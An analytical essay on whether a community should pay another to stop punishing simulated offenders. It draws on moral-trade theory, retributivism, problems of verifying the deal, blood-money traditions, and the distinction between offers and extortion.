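# Paying communities to stop punishing simulated offenders, and the extortion it can invite

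## The proposal to pay for an end to punishment

A buy-out of punishment is a bargain in which one community pays another to end or forgo the punishment of its offenders. In the version discussed here, the offenders are minds that run on computers, and a community punishes them because its members think they deserve it. The proposal assumes that these minds can suffer, which is a big assumption. Members of another community find that suffering terrible and would give up resources to stop it. Should they pay? Very little published work addresses this exact case, but a fair amount covers the related topics of trades between people with different moral views, ransom payments, and the theory of threats. The main worry, which comes from ransoms, is that paying to stop a harm may give somebody else a reason to start one.

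The proposal is set in a future where groups with different values live side by side and mostly govern themselves. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to expect at least the different values. People agree on a lot today, partly because health and wealth help with almost any goal, and partly because hardly anybody has reflected on ethics for very long. That agreement is no guide to how close their values will be after much more reflection and change. Future technology might let some people stay biologically human while others enhance themselves, or upload their minds to computers and then edit them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people's values could then diverge enormously.

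The proposal assumes, rather conveniently, that these groups share an enforcer, possibly an AI system, that upholds only a few rules between communities. For example, it stops invasions and theft and enforces contracts. It does not regulate how a community treats its own wrongdoers. If it banned the punishment, there would be no need to pay communities to stop.

A mind on a computer also differs from a prisoner in a cell because its whole state is a file. Whoever controls the hardware can pause it, store it, run it faster than a brain, or copy it onto another machine without leaving a trace on the original.

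### Retributivism and the thousand-year sentence

People may punish simulated offenders out of retributivism rather than sadism. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it has further good effects. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in her 2014 blog post *The future of punishment*, identifies two ideas characteristic of it. One is desert, which means that people are punished because of what they did, and the other is proportionality, which means that the severity of the punishment matches the seriousness of the crime. Consequentialists judge punishment by what it will achieve, such as deterrence or reform. Real justice systems mix the two approaches, and philosophers still debate them. Ryu and Sewell (2025), in *Punishing to Send a Message*, respond to a recent book-length defence of consequentialism by refusing to choose between it and retributivism. They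 hold that punishment is justified by the fitting message it expresses.

Retributivism's concern with desert protects the innocent as well as condemning the guilty, which is a reason to take it seriously even if it can look primitive to outsiders. In *More cyborg justice*, Roache imagines a society that cares about preventing crime but not about desert. A well-known study links maltreatment of children who have a certain genotype to a higher risk of antisocial behaviour later on, so social workers in this society could take abused children out of their homes, test them, and lock up for life the ones with the genotype. Roache expects her readers to find this abhorrent because the children have done nothing to deserve it. Desert also matters for the bargain, because a sincere retributivist has no wish to punish someone who did nothing wrong.

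Philosophers have already discussed artificially long sentences. In 2013 a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and murdered. Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, asked whether technology could make a sentence like that more severe. She considered longer lifespans, prisons that make time seem to drag, and robot guards, since human guards have an interest in keeping prisoners fairly content. She also considered uploading convicts' minds, which is the suggestion relevant to simulated offenders. According to a calculation she took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain does a thousand years of thinking in about eight and a half hours. An uploaded convict could therefore serve a thousand-year sentence in a working day, at far less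 cost to the taxpayer than keeping a body alive that long.

Roache herself had serious doubts that this would ever become practicable. Scanning a brain might transfer the person to the computer, or kill the person, or merely produce a copy, and she did not expect anyone to settle which of these it was with the confidence that a punishment would need. (If it merely produces a copy, it is far from obvious that the mind in the machine did anything wrong.)

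Roache did not advocate any of these punishments, although many people thought she did. A writer at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, complained that her post raised no ethical objections to its suggestions, and Roache later conceded that the post was much more emotional than her usual writing. She describes considering such punishments as an exercise in philosophy, not a proposal for reform. She wanted to know whether a pure retributivist, which she is not, would have to endorse them if technology could make punishment harsher without making it inhumane. At first she thought so, but she came to see the question as less simple, partly because it is hard to tell how a new method changes a punishment's severity. For example, many Americans on death row appeal for life imprisonment, which suggests that they consider the extra years in prison milder than execution.

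In a comment under the 2014 post, Roache added that she has no interest in making punishment more severe this way, but suspects that somebody might make a case for it as technology advances. The punishing community does make that case, and it has a territory and a data centre.

### Moral trade and the default option

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) argues that deep moral disagreement often makes trade possible. His main example involves two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to the global poor and doesn't think that animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria thinks she has roughly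 doubled her impact on animal suffering at a modest price.

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He calls it pure when both parties regard the result as morally superior, as Victoria and Paul do, and mixed in all other cases. If Victoria simply paid a stranger to stop eating meat, and the stranger agreed because he wanted the money, that would be a mixed trade. A buy-out can go either way. A punishing community that spends the payment on its own comfort has made a mixed trade. One that spends it on something it regards as morally weightier than the punishment it gave up, compensation for victims of crime perhaps, has made a pure one. (The paying community will want to ask about this before signing, since the money could also go towards catching and punishing more people.)

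The two communities disagree more sharply than Victoria and Paul, who merely care about different things. They are more like another of Ord's pairs, Rebecca and Christopher, who are about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control. Since both like Oxfam, they agree to give the money there instead. Ord points out that even people with diametrically opposed views on one issue can trade if there is another area where they are not opposed. For the communities, that area is ordinary resources such as energy and computing power, which both want more of.

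In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from January 2025, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc proposes a further test: each party to a moral trade must care how the other behaves and prefer that the other shared its beliefs. A Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days fail the test, because neither cares what the other does on those days. A buy-out passes easily, because the paying community's complaint is entirely about what happens inside another community's machines, and it would much rather the punishers changed their minds without being paid.

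Ord uses a graph to work out which deals are acceptable. Each available outcome is a point, and each axis shows its value on one party's moral view. One point is the default, which is what would happen if the parties did not trade. Either party can refuse to trade, so any outcome worse than the default for either of them is ruled out. In the remaining region, both do better than the default. A neutral onlooker would hope for an outcome in that region that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other.

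Simply freeing the offenders would not leave both communities better off. The paying community would be delighted, but the punishing community would lose something it cares about. Ord shows that in a case like this, a large enough side payment to the losing party can make both parties better off, and a buy-out is one such payment.

### The base example

Suppose a punishing community holds 100 simulated offenders and would give up a year of one offender's punishment for anything above 2 units of resources. The paying community would give up to 10 units to prevent the same year. (A year here means a year as the offender experiences it, because simulated minds can run a million times faster than normal.) At a price of *p*, the paying community gains 10 − *p* and the punishing community gains *p* − 2, so both prefer the deal to the default option whenever *p* is between 2 and 10.

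| Price per offender per year | Paying community's gain | Punishing community's gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | Punishing community refuses |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Both accept |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | Both accept |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | Both accept |
| 11 | −1 | 9 | Paying community refuses |

At a price of 6 per offender for each year of punishment prevented, the paying community pays 600 for something worth 1,000 to it, and the punishing community receives 600 for something it valued at 200. Each side therefore gains 400, or 4 per offender. The two gains add up to 8 per offender at any price, and the price determines only how the 8 is divided. Ord leaves that division to bargaining theory. A price of 6 splits the 8 evenly, and it is also the result of the mathematician John Nash's standard formula, which maximises (10 − *p*)(*p* − 2).

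Splitting resources evenly need not split the moral gains evenly, because the units measure what each side would give up, which depends on its wealth as well as how much it cares. Ord doubts that moral gains can be sensibly added up across different moral views. The table includes the offenders, who presumably gain the most, only through the paying community's 10. It leaves out the people they wronged, some of whom may want the punishment to continue. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make things worse in the view of people outside it.

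The 400 also depends on the offenders being real, the seller being sincere, and somebody having verified the release. Real offenders already exist and did what the community accuses them of. A sincere seller would have gone on punishing without the deal, and did not start punishing in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord calls the buyer's confidence that the punishment would have continued "counterfactual trust". If the seller was about to free the offenders anyway, the paying community has spent 600 and prevented nothing.

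### Checking that the punishment has stopped

Ord uses the term "factual trust" for confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Buying fruit at a greengrocer's requires little of it, because the customer leaves with the fruit. A moral trade tends to be harder to check, because it may last for years and the seller usually provides the service where the buyer can't see it, as when Paul eats dinner without Victoria there.

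Ordinary people seem to spot this problem quickly. In a 2024 survey of 2,244 Americans, Pelc described a deal in which the respondent and a political opponent named Taylor would each redirect $100 from their own cause to a charity. When the causes were Democratic and Republican ones, 86.2 percent said they would agree, and when they were pro-choice and pro-life groups, 73 percent did. Pelc also asked for people's main concern. In the party-political version, 305 of 1,122 chose distrust of Taylor, more than chose any other listed worry, though 477 chose "none of the above". Only 160 chose the view that people should not make deals over moral or political beliefs. A hypothetical $100 deal is very different from paying a community to stop punishing simulated prisoners, so the high rates of agreement may not carry over. The distrust probably does, because a community would find it harder to prove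 that it had stopped than Taylor would to show a receipt.

Ord does not discuss simulations, and how his remedies would apply to them is guesswork for now, based on how ordinary computers behave. If the paying community knows about an offender, the punishing community can shut down the program in front of an inspector, or send the file to the paying community, which can wake the offender somewhere pleasant. Either step accounts for one running copy but doesn't show that there are no others. Another could sit on a disk in a drawer for fifty years before anyone ran it. The inspector has to rule out copies on every machine that the punishing community can reach.

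Inspectors might partly check for hidden sufferers by counting processors. Minds need processors to run, and processors draw electricity and give off heat. If inspectors know how many chips a community owns and can account for what most of them are doing, any hidden sufferers have to fit into the remaining capacity. How small that remainder must be depends on how little computing power a mind needs, which nobody knows. Encryption could conceal what a machine is computing even from someone standing next to it. A community that accepts inspectors in every data centre also gives up a good deal of its self-government. An automated inspector that reports only "clean" or "not clean" would intrude less, and the shared enforcer is the obvious candidate to run it.

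Fast simulation makes all this worse. A hidden copy running at a million times normal speed could serve Roache's thousand-year sentence overnight. The annual inspection would then find an idle machine, even though the seller had taken the payment and still carried out the punishment.

Financial incentives can help enforce a deal when inspection is imperfect. Ord suggests occasional checks, which turn a single encounter into a repeated one, so each side risks losing future business if it cheats. He also suggests escrow, in which each party deposits money that it forfeits if it breaks the deal. A large enough deposit gives people a reason to stay honest even when cheating would probably go undetected.

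The base example gives an idea of how big. Suppose that the paying community pays its 600 at the end of each year, after an inspection that catches a hidden copy with probability *q*. A seller who secretly goes on punishing all 100 offenders keeps something it values at 200, and risks losing the 600 plus its deposit *D*. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *q*(600 + *D*) exceeds 200. Without any deposit, *q* has to be more than one third. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the deposit has to be above 1,400. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to be above 19,400, which is more than thirty years of payments. (These figures leave out the later years' business that an exposed cheat would lose, so they are somewhat too high.)

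If the cheat can fit a thousand years of punishment between two inspections, it stands to gain 200,000 instead of 200, and with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the deposit rises to about 2 million. The deposit therefore has to scale with how much punishment the seller's hardware could carry out unobserved, and depends little on the length of the contract.

The seller needs protection too, since a buyer could secure the offenders' release and then stop paying. The simplest protection is to keep the offenders' files and resume the punishment if the payments stop. Victoria and Paul have a similar arrangement, since either of them can quit at any time. But a seller who keeps the files can also run them in secret or demand more money later. It would probably be safer for the paying community to place several years of payments in escrow at the start, and for the seller to hand over or delete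 every file. However, people who care enough about the offenders to pay for them may well regard deletion as killing them.

### The case for large gains

MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful about trades of this kind. They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Though he controls a tiny share of the world's wealth, he could end up with most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money. People with different moral aims could trade in the same way. If most people have common-sense ideals that the Milky Way alone could satisfy, and a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as it can, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take the other accessible galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted.

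They also expect bargaining to become easier. Superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad", so mutual distrust would matter less. The costs of arranging a deal would be tiny compared with the gains, and AI delegates could search for as long as necessary for deals that no human would have noticed. The Forethought essay comes closest to describing a buy-out when it discusses the welfare of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if most people care little about it, a minority who do care could bargain for considerable improvements, provided these are cheap enough.

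That passage is about indifference, but a retributivist isn't indifferent. An owner who didn't care about the minds on his machines would sell for almost nothing, so the 2 in the base example would be close to 0. An iron-clad contract also only partly solves the problem of the hidden copy. It can make the penalty certain once somebody has detected a breach, but detection was the hard part. Superintelligent inspectors might be very good at detection, but the people hiding the copies would have superintelligent help too.

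MacAskill and Moorhouse's most serious reservation is about threats, which they think could undo much of the benefit, though they say they have not studied them in depth. They also doubt that there is much to gain from trade when each side has a use for unlimited resources and wants to do something very particular with them. In this respect, a retributivist community looks like a fairly good trading partner. There are only so many offenders, and proportionality limits what each of them deserves, so the community should run out of deserved punishment to inflict long before it runs out of other uses for resources. A rich community might be able to pay for an end to all of the punishment. This assumes, however, that people who sincerely believe a murderer deserves a thousand years would accept payment to let him off.

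## Whether believers in deserved punishment would sell it

Retributivists disagree about why deserved punishment is right, and their reasons affect whether money could persuade them to stop. Some think deserved suffering makes the world better. Money could persuade them, at least in principle, because other things make the world better too. Others think punishing the guilty is a duty, and a payment for neglecting it looks like a bribe to them.

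*Retributive Justice* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case that separates the desire for deterrence from the desire for deserved punishment. A judge must sentence a rapist who can no longer attack anyone because of an illness. She could send him to enjoy himself on a tropical island, on condition that he regularly goes to a prison there to be filmed in prison clothes. The public would believe he was suffering, so the footage would deter other people as well as a real sentence would. Many people still think this would be unjust. A community that punished simulated offenders only for deterrence would probably be cheap to buy out, since the paying community could supply convincing fake footage, but retributivists would want the offenders to actually be punished.

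### Punishment as a good and punishment as a duty

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, the best-known modern defender of the first view, holds that it is intrinsically good for the guilty to get what they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that other goods can outweigh the small good of punishing a minor wrong, and that a society has to weigh the value of punishment against its costs. The seller in the base example, with its minimum price of 2 units, reasons in this way. Moore would presumably want a much higher price to leave a murderer unpunished.

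Value-based retributivists also have a reason to spend the payment on more punishment. Suppose the selling community's minimum price for one year of relief is 2 because catching and punishing another offender for a year costs 2. A payment of 6 for that year then funds three years of punishment elsewhere. The seller thinks the world has improved, but the paying community has funded a net increase in the suffering it wanted to end. A contract could forbid spending the payment on punishment, but the seller could then spend it on roads and move its existing road budget to punishment.

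*The Intrinsic Good of Justice* contrasts Moore's position with one it calls "strictly deontological", meaning concerned with duties, not outcomes. On Moore's view, a good state of affairs exists as soon as somebody carries out a just punishment. On the deontological view, the act of punishing is itself right and there is no total amount of justice to increase, so three punishments elsewhere would not make up for one that the community owed and failed to carry out.

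Real retributivists don't all fit neatly into these two groups. Moore himself writes that an offender's guilt gives society a duty to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he can be read as saying either that this duty follows from the value of deserved punishment or that it exists alongside that value. Many duty-based theorists think the duty is only *pro tanto*, meaning it is a real reason to punish but a strong enough reason against punishing can defeat it. Calling punishment a duty therefore doesn't settle whether a community could sell it, because that also depends on whether money can count as a reason against punishing.

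### Kant's refusal, and money for crime victims

Immanuel Kant thought that deserved punishment could not be sold. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he considers a proposal to spare a criminal condemned to death if he volunteers for dangerous medical experiments and survives them, so that doctors can learn something useful to the public. Kant replies that a court would reject the proposal with scorn, because justice stops being justice once anyone gives it up for a price. The price in his example is medical knowledge that benefits everyone, and no one receives money, so his objection also covers a buy-out whose proceeds go to a hospital.

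Kant is strict in other ways too. He writes that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they ought first to execute the last murderer in their prison. But he would be an awkward ally for the punishing community. He insists that the execution be free of any maltreatment that would degrade the humanity of the person who suffers it, which is hard to square with a thousand years of simulated misery. He also allows an exception. If a murder had so many accomplices that executing them all would leave the state almost without subjects, the sovereign could deport them instead, as an act of grace outside the ordinary law. (Some scholars deny that Kant was a pure retributivist at all.)

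The 600 units from the base example might go to crime victims, whom the punishing community also has a duty to help. If its duty to punish is only *pro tanto*, the community could argue that it is balancing the two duties, as it routinely does. A prosecutor who drops a burglary case so that the city can afford a women's shelter hasn't taken a bribe. But the prosecutor has to choose because the budget is tight, whereas the punishing community has to choose because the paying community attached a condition to its money. A judge who frees a murderer in return for a donation to an orphanage has sold the verdict, even if she keeps nothing for herself.

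The comparison with the judge seems right for judges, who are supposed to apply the law regardless of what anyone offers. It is weaker for a legislature, which sets sentences and already takes their cost into account. A duty-based community might therefore accept money for victims by shortening its sentences in general rather than releasing particular people for cash. Kant would probably still consider this a sale of punishment. Somebody with a weaker duty-based view could accept the arrangement in good conscience, particularly if the victims had asked for it.

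The paying community might get further by asking for a different punishment than by asking for none. Retributivists disagree about what wrongdoers deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists suffering, loss of liberty, a life that goes less well, and guilt. The philosopher Leora Dahan Katz argues that people connected to a wrongdoer must distance themselves from the wrong. She thinks harsh treatment is only one of many ways to do this, and that punishers have a duty to mitigate what they do. Alec Walen thinks wrongdoers owe a debt to the public, which the state can collect partly through fines or community service.

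These philosophers don't discuss payments from outsiders, but their views suggest a cheaper deal. The punishing community could keep its offenders confined but stop hurting them, and put them to work to benefit their victims, which a mind on a computer can do as well as anyone. A community that thinks offenders deserve to lose their liberty would give up almost nothing by agreeing, while one that thinks they deserve to suffer would give up nearly everything it wanted from the punishment, and renaming the punishment wouldn't change that.

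### How many people want punishment without end

Most people who want wrongdoers to suffer want it for a small number of serious criminals and for a limited time. Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, tried to find out how many want more than that. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

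- "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", the purpose being "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- Given the chance, the participant would "create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- "We should have a system in the world" that does this to deserving people.

To pass the strict test, participants who agreed also had to choose "Forever" when asked how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should experience "extreme, unbearable pain". The other options ranged from "Not at all" to "Millions of years". They also had to answer at least 1 percent to the question "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?"

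| Statement the participant agreed with | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| We should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Althaus and colleagues give several good reasons to doubt these figures. The questions are abstract, and online participants hurry because they earn more per hour that way. Some may have taken the first statement as a chance to condemn evil people. The samples were also not representative. In one American sample, 39 percent described themselves as atheist or agnostic, compared with roughly 14 percent in another that was closer to national surveys. The data from Pakistan were the least reliable. Only 13 percent of participants there passed the checks. Of those who passed, 51 percent wanted to create hell, 25 percent also chose "Forever",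 and 10.5 percent met the whole test.

A reader on an online forum also questioned an absurd result in the supplementary tables, which seemed to show a quarter of Chinese participants condemning at least 58 percent of humanity to eternal pain. The team replied that those tables included people who had failed the checks. Among the Chinese participants who passed, the top quarter condemned at least 10 percent. The reader answered that such a large gap suggested careless responding in China, and that some careless participants had probably passed the checks too. The team replied that careless people would rarely pass the combined test by chance, and that the share who passed it hardly changed when the team removed all the attention checks.

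A rough calculation supports the team's view that random answers don't explain the reported figures. Someone who clicked at random would agree with the hell statement three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in eleven, so they would do both about 4 percent of the time, well below those figures. Someone who always clicked the most extreme answer would do both every time, but most of these people should be caught by the quality checks, which excluded anyone whose answers implied that more than 110 percent of humanity deserved either an extremely happy life or eternal pain. The exact percentages still deserve little weight, and the differences between countries deserve less. A noticeable minority would probably endorse endless punishment in a survey, but that doesn't show they would build it.

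The survey measured support for punishment, not the price at which people would give it up, but the "Forever" answers make buy-outs look less promising. A community will run out of deserved punishment to inflict only if it keeps punishment proportionate to the offense, and someone who wants endless pain for 1 percent of humanity (about 80 million people) has abandoned that limit.

Althaus and colleagues expect the fanatics among these people to be poor trading partners. By fanatics they mean people who are certain they are right, divide the world into good and evil, and will use any means, including violence. Fanatics may regard any compromise as a betrayal, whatever its terms. Their aims often leave no middle ground, as with the Nazi aim of eliminating the Jews, and perhaps no amount of resources would satisfy them. Their threats are also easier to believe than their promises. Anyone who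 thinks the buyers are evil has little reason to keep a promise to them, which makes the problem of the hidden copy worse.

Fanatical movements also make it dangerous for a leader to sell. Members may compete to prove their commitment by demanding ever crueller punishments, until someone who suggests only execution looks like a traitor. In 1995 a Jewish extremist assassinated Israel's prime minister, who had been willing to compromise. But Althaus and colleagues distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction, and note that fanatical movements contain conformists and cynics as well as true believers. Wanting a murderer to suffer doesn't make somebody a fanatic, so their argument doesn't show how ordinary retributivists would respond to an offer.

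### When an offer of money backfires

Ordinary people can also react badly when offered money to compromise on something they hold sacred. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for material goods. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran experiments on such values with Palestinians and Israelis. Material incentives to compromise increased violent opposition to the deal. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

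The anthropologist Scott Atran describes one of the deals in an article on the website of the Library of Social Science (2016). Palestinians would give up sovereignty over Jerusalem, or the refugees' claim to return to their homes in Israel, in exchange for an autonomous state on the rest of their pre-1967 lands. In another version, the United States and Europe would also give every Palestinian family substantial long-term economic aid. Adding the aid made Palestinians more opposed to the deal, contrary to a simple cost-benefit view.

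The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes similar results from Iran, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan. In a 2010 study, Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as a sacred right were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included substantial aid or an easing of sanctions. Jeremy Ginges's explanation, in National Geographic's *In conflicts over beliefs and values, symbolic gestures matter more than reason*, is that people find it distasteful to weigh moral commitments in terms of costs and benefits, so such offers anger them.

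These studies asked about hypothetical deals, so participants lost nothing by expressing anger. The participants were also in bitter conflicts, which the two communities may not be. Still, the results make it risky to assume that raising *p* always makes a sale more likely. If the punishing community holds desert sacred, an offer of 6 units could leave it keener on punishment than no offer. A symbolic concession might work better. For instance, the paying community could publicly acknowledge that the offenders did terrible things and that their victims have a right to be angry. A suffering-averse community would have to give up some pride to do this, but no resources.

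*Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment*, a paper in Psychological Science, reports a similar result for punishment itself, from four experiments with 1,495 American adults. In one, participants could punish someone who had made an unfair offer to another person in a game with real money. A bonus for punishing cut their willingness to do it nearly in half. Participants judging hypothetical cases thought worse of punishers who accepted payment and considered their actions less acceptable. The proposed explanation is that punishing a wrongdoer signals good character, and payment weakens that signal. Willingness recovered when the payment was large enough, or when the experimenter told participants that paid punishment still signals virtue.

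The participants were paid to punish, whereas a buy-out pays people to stop, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Taken at face value, it implies that the paying community could reduce punishment by offering a small fee for carrying it out, but that seems unwise. If the signalling explanation is right, though, accepting money to stop could also look bad, and publicly refusing it would be a good way to look principled. A payment to a victims' fund would damage the seller's reputation less than cash would. So would a secret payment, but the deal would be hard to keep secret with inspectors in every data centre.

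### Laws that put a price on killing

For more than a thousand years, some legal traditions have let people accept money in place of punishment. Classical Islamic law treats murder largely as a wrong against the victim's family. The heirs may demand the killer's execution, forgive him without payment, or accept blood money, known as *diya*, instead of the execution. The Qur'an presents this leniency as a mercy from God, so a family that accepts payment hasn't betrayed its religion.

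The traditional amount for a man's life was a hundred camels, which modern states convert into currency. In 2011 Saudi Arabia roughly tripled its official figure, to 400,000 riyals for an intentional killing. But heirs who can insist on an execution can ask for as much as they think the killer's supporters will raise.

The case of Abdul Rahim, a driver from the Indian state of Kerala, shows how far the two can differ. A Saudi court had sentenced him to death over the 2006 death of a disabled boy in his care. In 2024 the boy's family agreed to accept 15 million riyals, about $4 million and more than 37 times the official figure. Strangers raised the money by crowdfunding, and the court lifted the death sentence. In May 2025 it still sentenced him to twenty years in prison, including time already served, because the family could waive only its own claim and the state had a separate one.

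Other families refuse. A court in Yemen sentenced Nimisha Priya, a nurse who also comes from Kerala, to death for killing Talal Abdo Mahdi in 2017. Her supporters offered his family a reported $1 million. Shortly before the planned execution in July 2025, Mahdi's brother told the BBC that the family would accept only retaliation under God's law. The authorities postponed the execution, but he kept rejecting blood money in public, even though his religion allowed him to accept it.

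It is difficult to tell whether demands have risen. The official Saudi figure has risen, and 15 million riyals is an enormous sum, but newspapers report cases like Rahim's because they are extreme. Finding out whether the typical family now asks for more would require a record of ordinary settlements, most of which are private.

Early Germanic law dealt with the pricing problem by fixing the amounts in advance. A killer and his relatives could end a feud by paying the victim's relatives a *wergild*, or "man-price", which depended on the victim's rank. Under the law of the Salian Franks, the wergild was 200 gold coins for a free Frank and 600 for a man in the king's service. Some families evidently preferred revenge. In 779 Charlemagne ordered his officials to send him anyone who refused compensation, so that he could move them somewhere they would do no harm.

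These laws are the best evidence that sincere believers in deserved punishment will sometimes sell it. But selling is probably easier under these laws than in a buy-out, because blood money usually comes from the killer's side and serves as an admission that the killer owes something, whereas the community paying for a buy-out thinks the whole punishment is wrong. Rahim's crowdfunders are more like that community, since they were strangers who wanted to save a man's life.

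The right to waive the punishment also belongs to particular people in these traditions, though philosophers disagree about whether it should. Hobbes and Locke thought the right to punish starts with individuals, who hand it over to the state. Antony Duff, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks only the state may punish crimes, on behalf of the whole community. The paying community would have one seller to persuade if the punishing community sides with Duff, but could have 100 sellers for 100 offenders if victims decide. Some victims would accept very little and others would refuse any sum.

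### Who sells cheaply

A paying community with a limited budget will start with the cheapest offers, which come from the sellers who care least about deserved punishment. Some of these sellers are sincere but lukewarm or poor. Others are opportunists who have no moral wish to punish but feign one because it can be profitable.

Suppose there are 100 punishing communities, each with the same number of offenders. Eighty are sincere, and 20 are opportunists who would stop punishing if nobody was buying. The opportunists accept any price. At a price of 3 per offender per year, 10 of the sincere communities sell, and at a price of 6, 40 of them do. (All of these numbers are invented.)

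| Price | Sincere sellers | Opportunist sellers | Opportunists' share of sellers | Cost per year of punishment really prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 67% | 9 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 33% | 9 |

The lower price does not reduce the cost of preventing a year of punishment. At 3, the paying community pays 30 sellers, of whom only 10 would otherwise have continued punishing, so each year of punishment it actually prevents costs 9. At 6, it pays 60 sellers, of whom 40 would have continued, and the cost is again 9. That is just below the 10 that a prevented year is worth to the community, but the higher price frees four times as many people from punishment that would have happened.

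The example also shows that a buyer learns little from a seller's willingness to deal. Before any offer, the chance that a community is an opportunist is 20 percent. If it accepts 6, the chance rises to 33 percent, so the seller is still probably sincere. Accepting 3 is stronger evidence of opportunism, although a poor community with sincere beliefs might do the same. A refusal doesn't prove sincerity, because a patient opportunist would also turn down the first offer and wait for a better one.

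Even at a price of 6, 40 sincere communities refuse to sell. These communities care most about deserved punishment, and people who want punishment to last forever are more likely to live in them than in communities that sell. The paying community may therefore be unable, at any price, to free the offenders it would most like to free.

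## Telling an offer to stop from a threat to start

An opportunist and a sincere community can sell the same promise at the same price, yet only the opportunist seems to be extorting anyone. Maximilian Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply with a demand, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Extortion is a demand for payment backed by a threat. The definitions of threat and offer need a default option against which to judge whether someone is worse or better off.

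### Why the gains look the same

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing vast future suffering, gives a simple case of extortion in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If he pays, he is $9,000 better off than if she presses the button, and she is $1,500 better off. Baumann points out that bargaining over gains from trade has the same payoff structure.

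The base example works the same way. Suppose an opportunist attaches no value to punishment, and running it costs 1 unit per offender per year in electricity. If the paying community buys a year of relief for 6, it still gains 4, and the opportunist gains 7, the 6 it receives plus the 1 it saves. The gains total 11, compared with 8 when the seller is sincere, so by that measure alone the opportunist is the better trading partner.

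The result changes if the comparison starts from what each seller would do without a buyer. The opportunist would switch its machines off, so the paying community loses 6, the opportunist gains 6, and the deal spares nobody from punishment. The sincere seller would go on punishing, so each side still gains 4.

The wording of a proposal doesn't help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, any ordinary offer has the same logical form as a threat, because both promise some consequence if and only if the other person does something. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a drug company selling a cure. The encyclopedia distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, whereas a travel agent is making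 an offer because people who don't pay the agent normally get no holiday.

### Five communities

Suppose buyers first appeared ten years ago, and five communities now say they will stop punishing for 6 units per offender per year.

- The believers have punished serious criminals for three hundred years because they think the criminals deserve it.
- The stretchers are the same community after a change of policy. When buyers appeared, they lengthened the standard sentence from 100 years to 200.
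- The makers design minds so that nearly all of them will commit a serious crime, and then punish them for it. They began long before there were any buyers, because they felt the world contained too little justice.
- The opportunists hold real criminals but don't believe in desert. They began punishing when the first buyer turned up, and would stop if the buyers went away.
- The converts punished nobody until they learned that other communities pay for mercy. They then talked themselves into retributivism, and would now go on punishing without any payment.

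The makers discussed here sincerely believe they are doing justice, however strange their idea of it. Makers who created offenders in order to sell their release would be opportunists, and the profit they could make is a separate problem.

### What normally happens and what ought to happen

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". As Kiener explains, Nozick used two baselines. The statistical baseline is the course of events people would normally expect, and the moral baseline is the course of events morality requires. They usually coincide, but they differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality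 requires, because the owner shouldn't be beating anybody. When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

The believers and the makers have always punished, so on the statistical baseline they are making offers. The stretchers, the opportunists and the converts departed from what was normal when they started, so a demand for payment then would have been a threat. But every year of punishment makes it more normal. The opportunists have now punished for ten years, and a newcomer would expect them to continue. A community can therefore turn a threat into an offer by carrying it out for long enough, which is a serious defect in a test for extortion.

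The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes a related complaint from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not threatening them. Similarly, a community might double its sentences after a crime wave with no buyer in mind, and the statistical baseline would not distinguish it from the stretchers.

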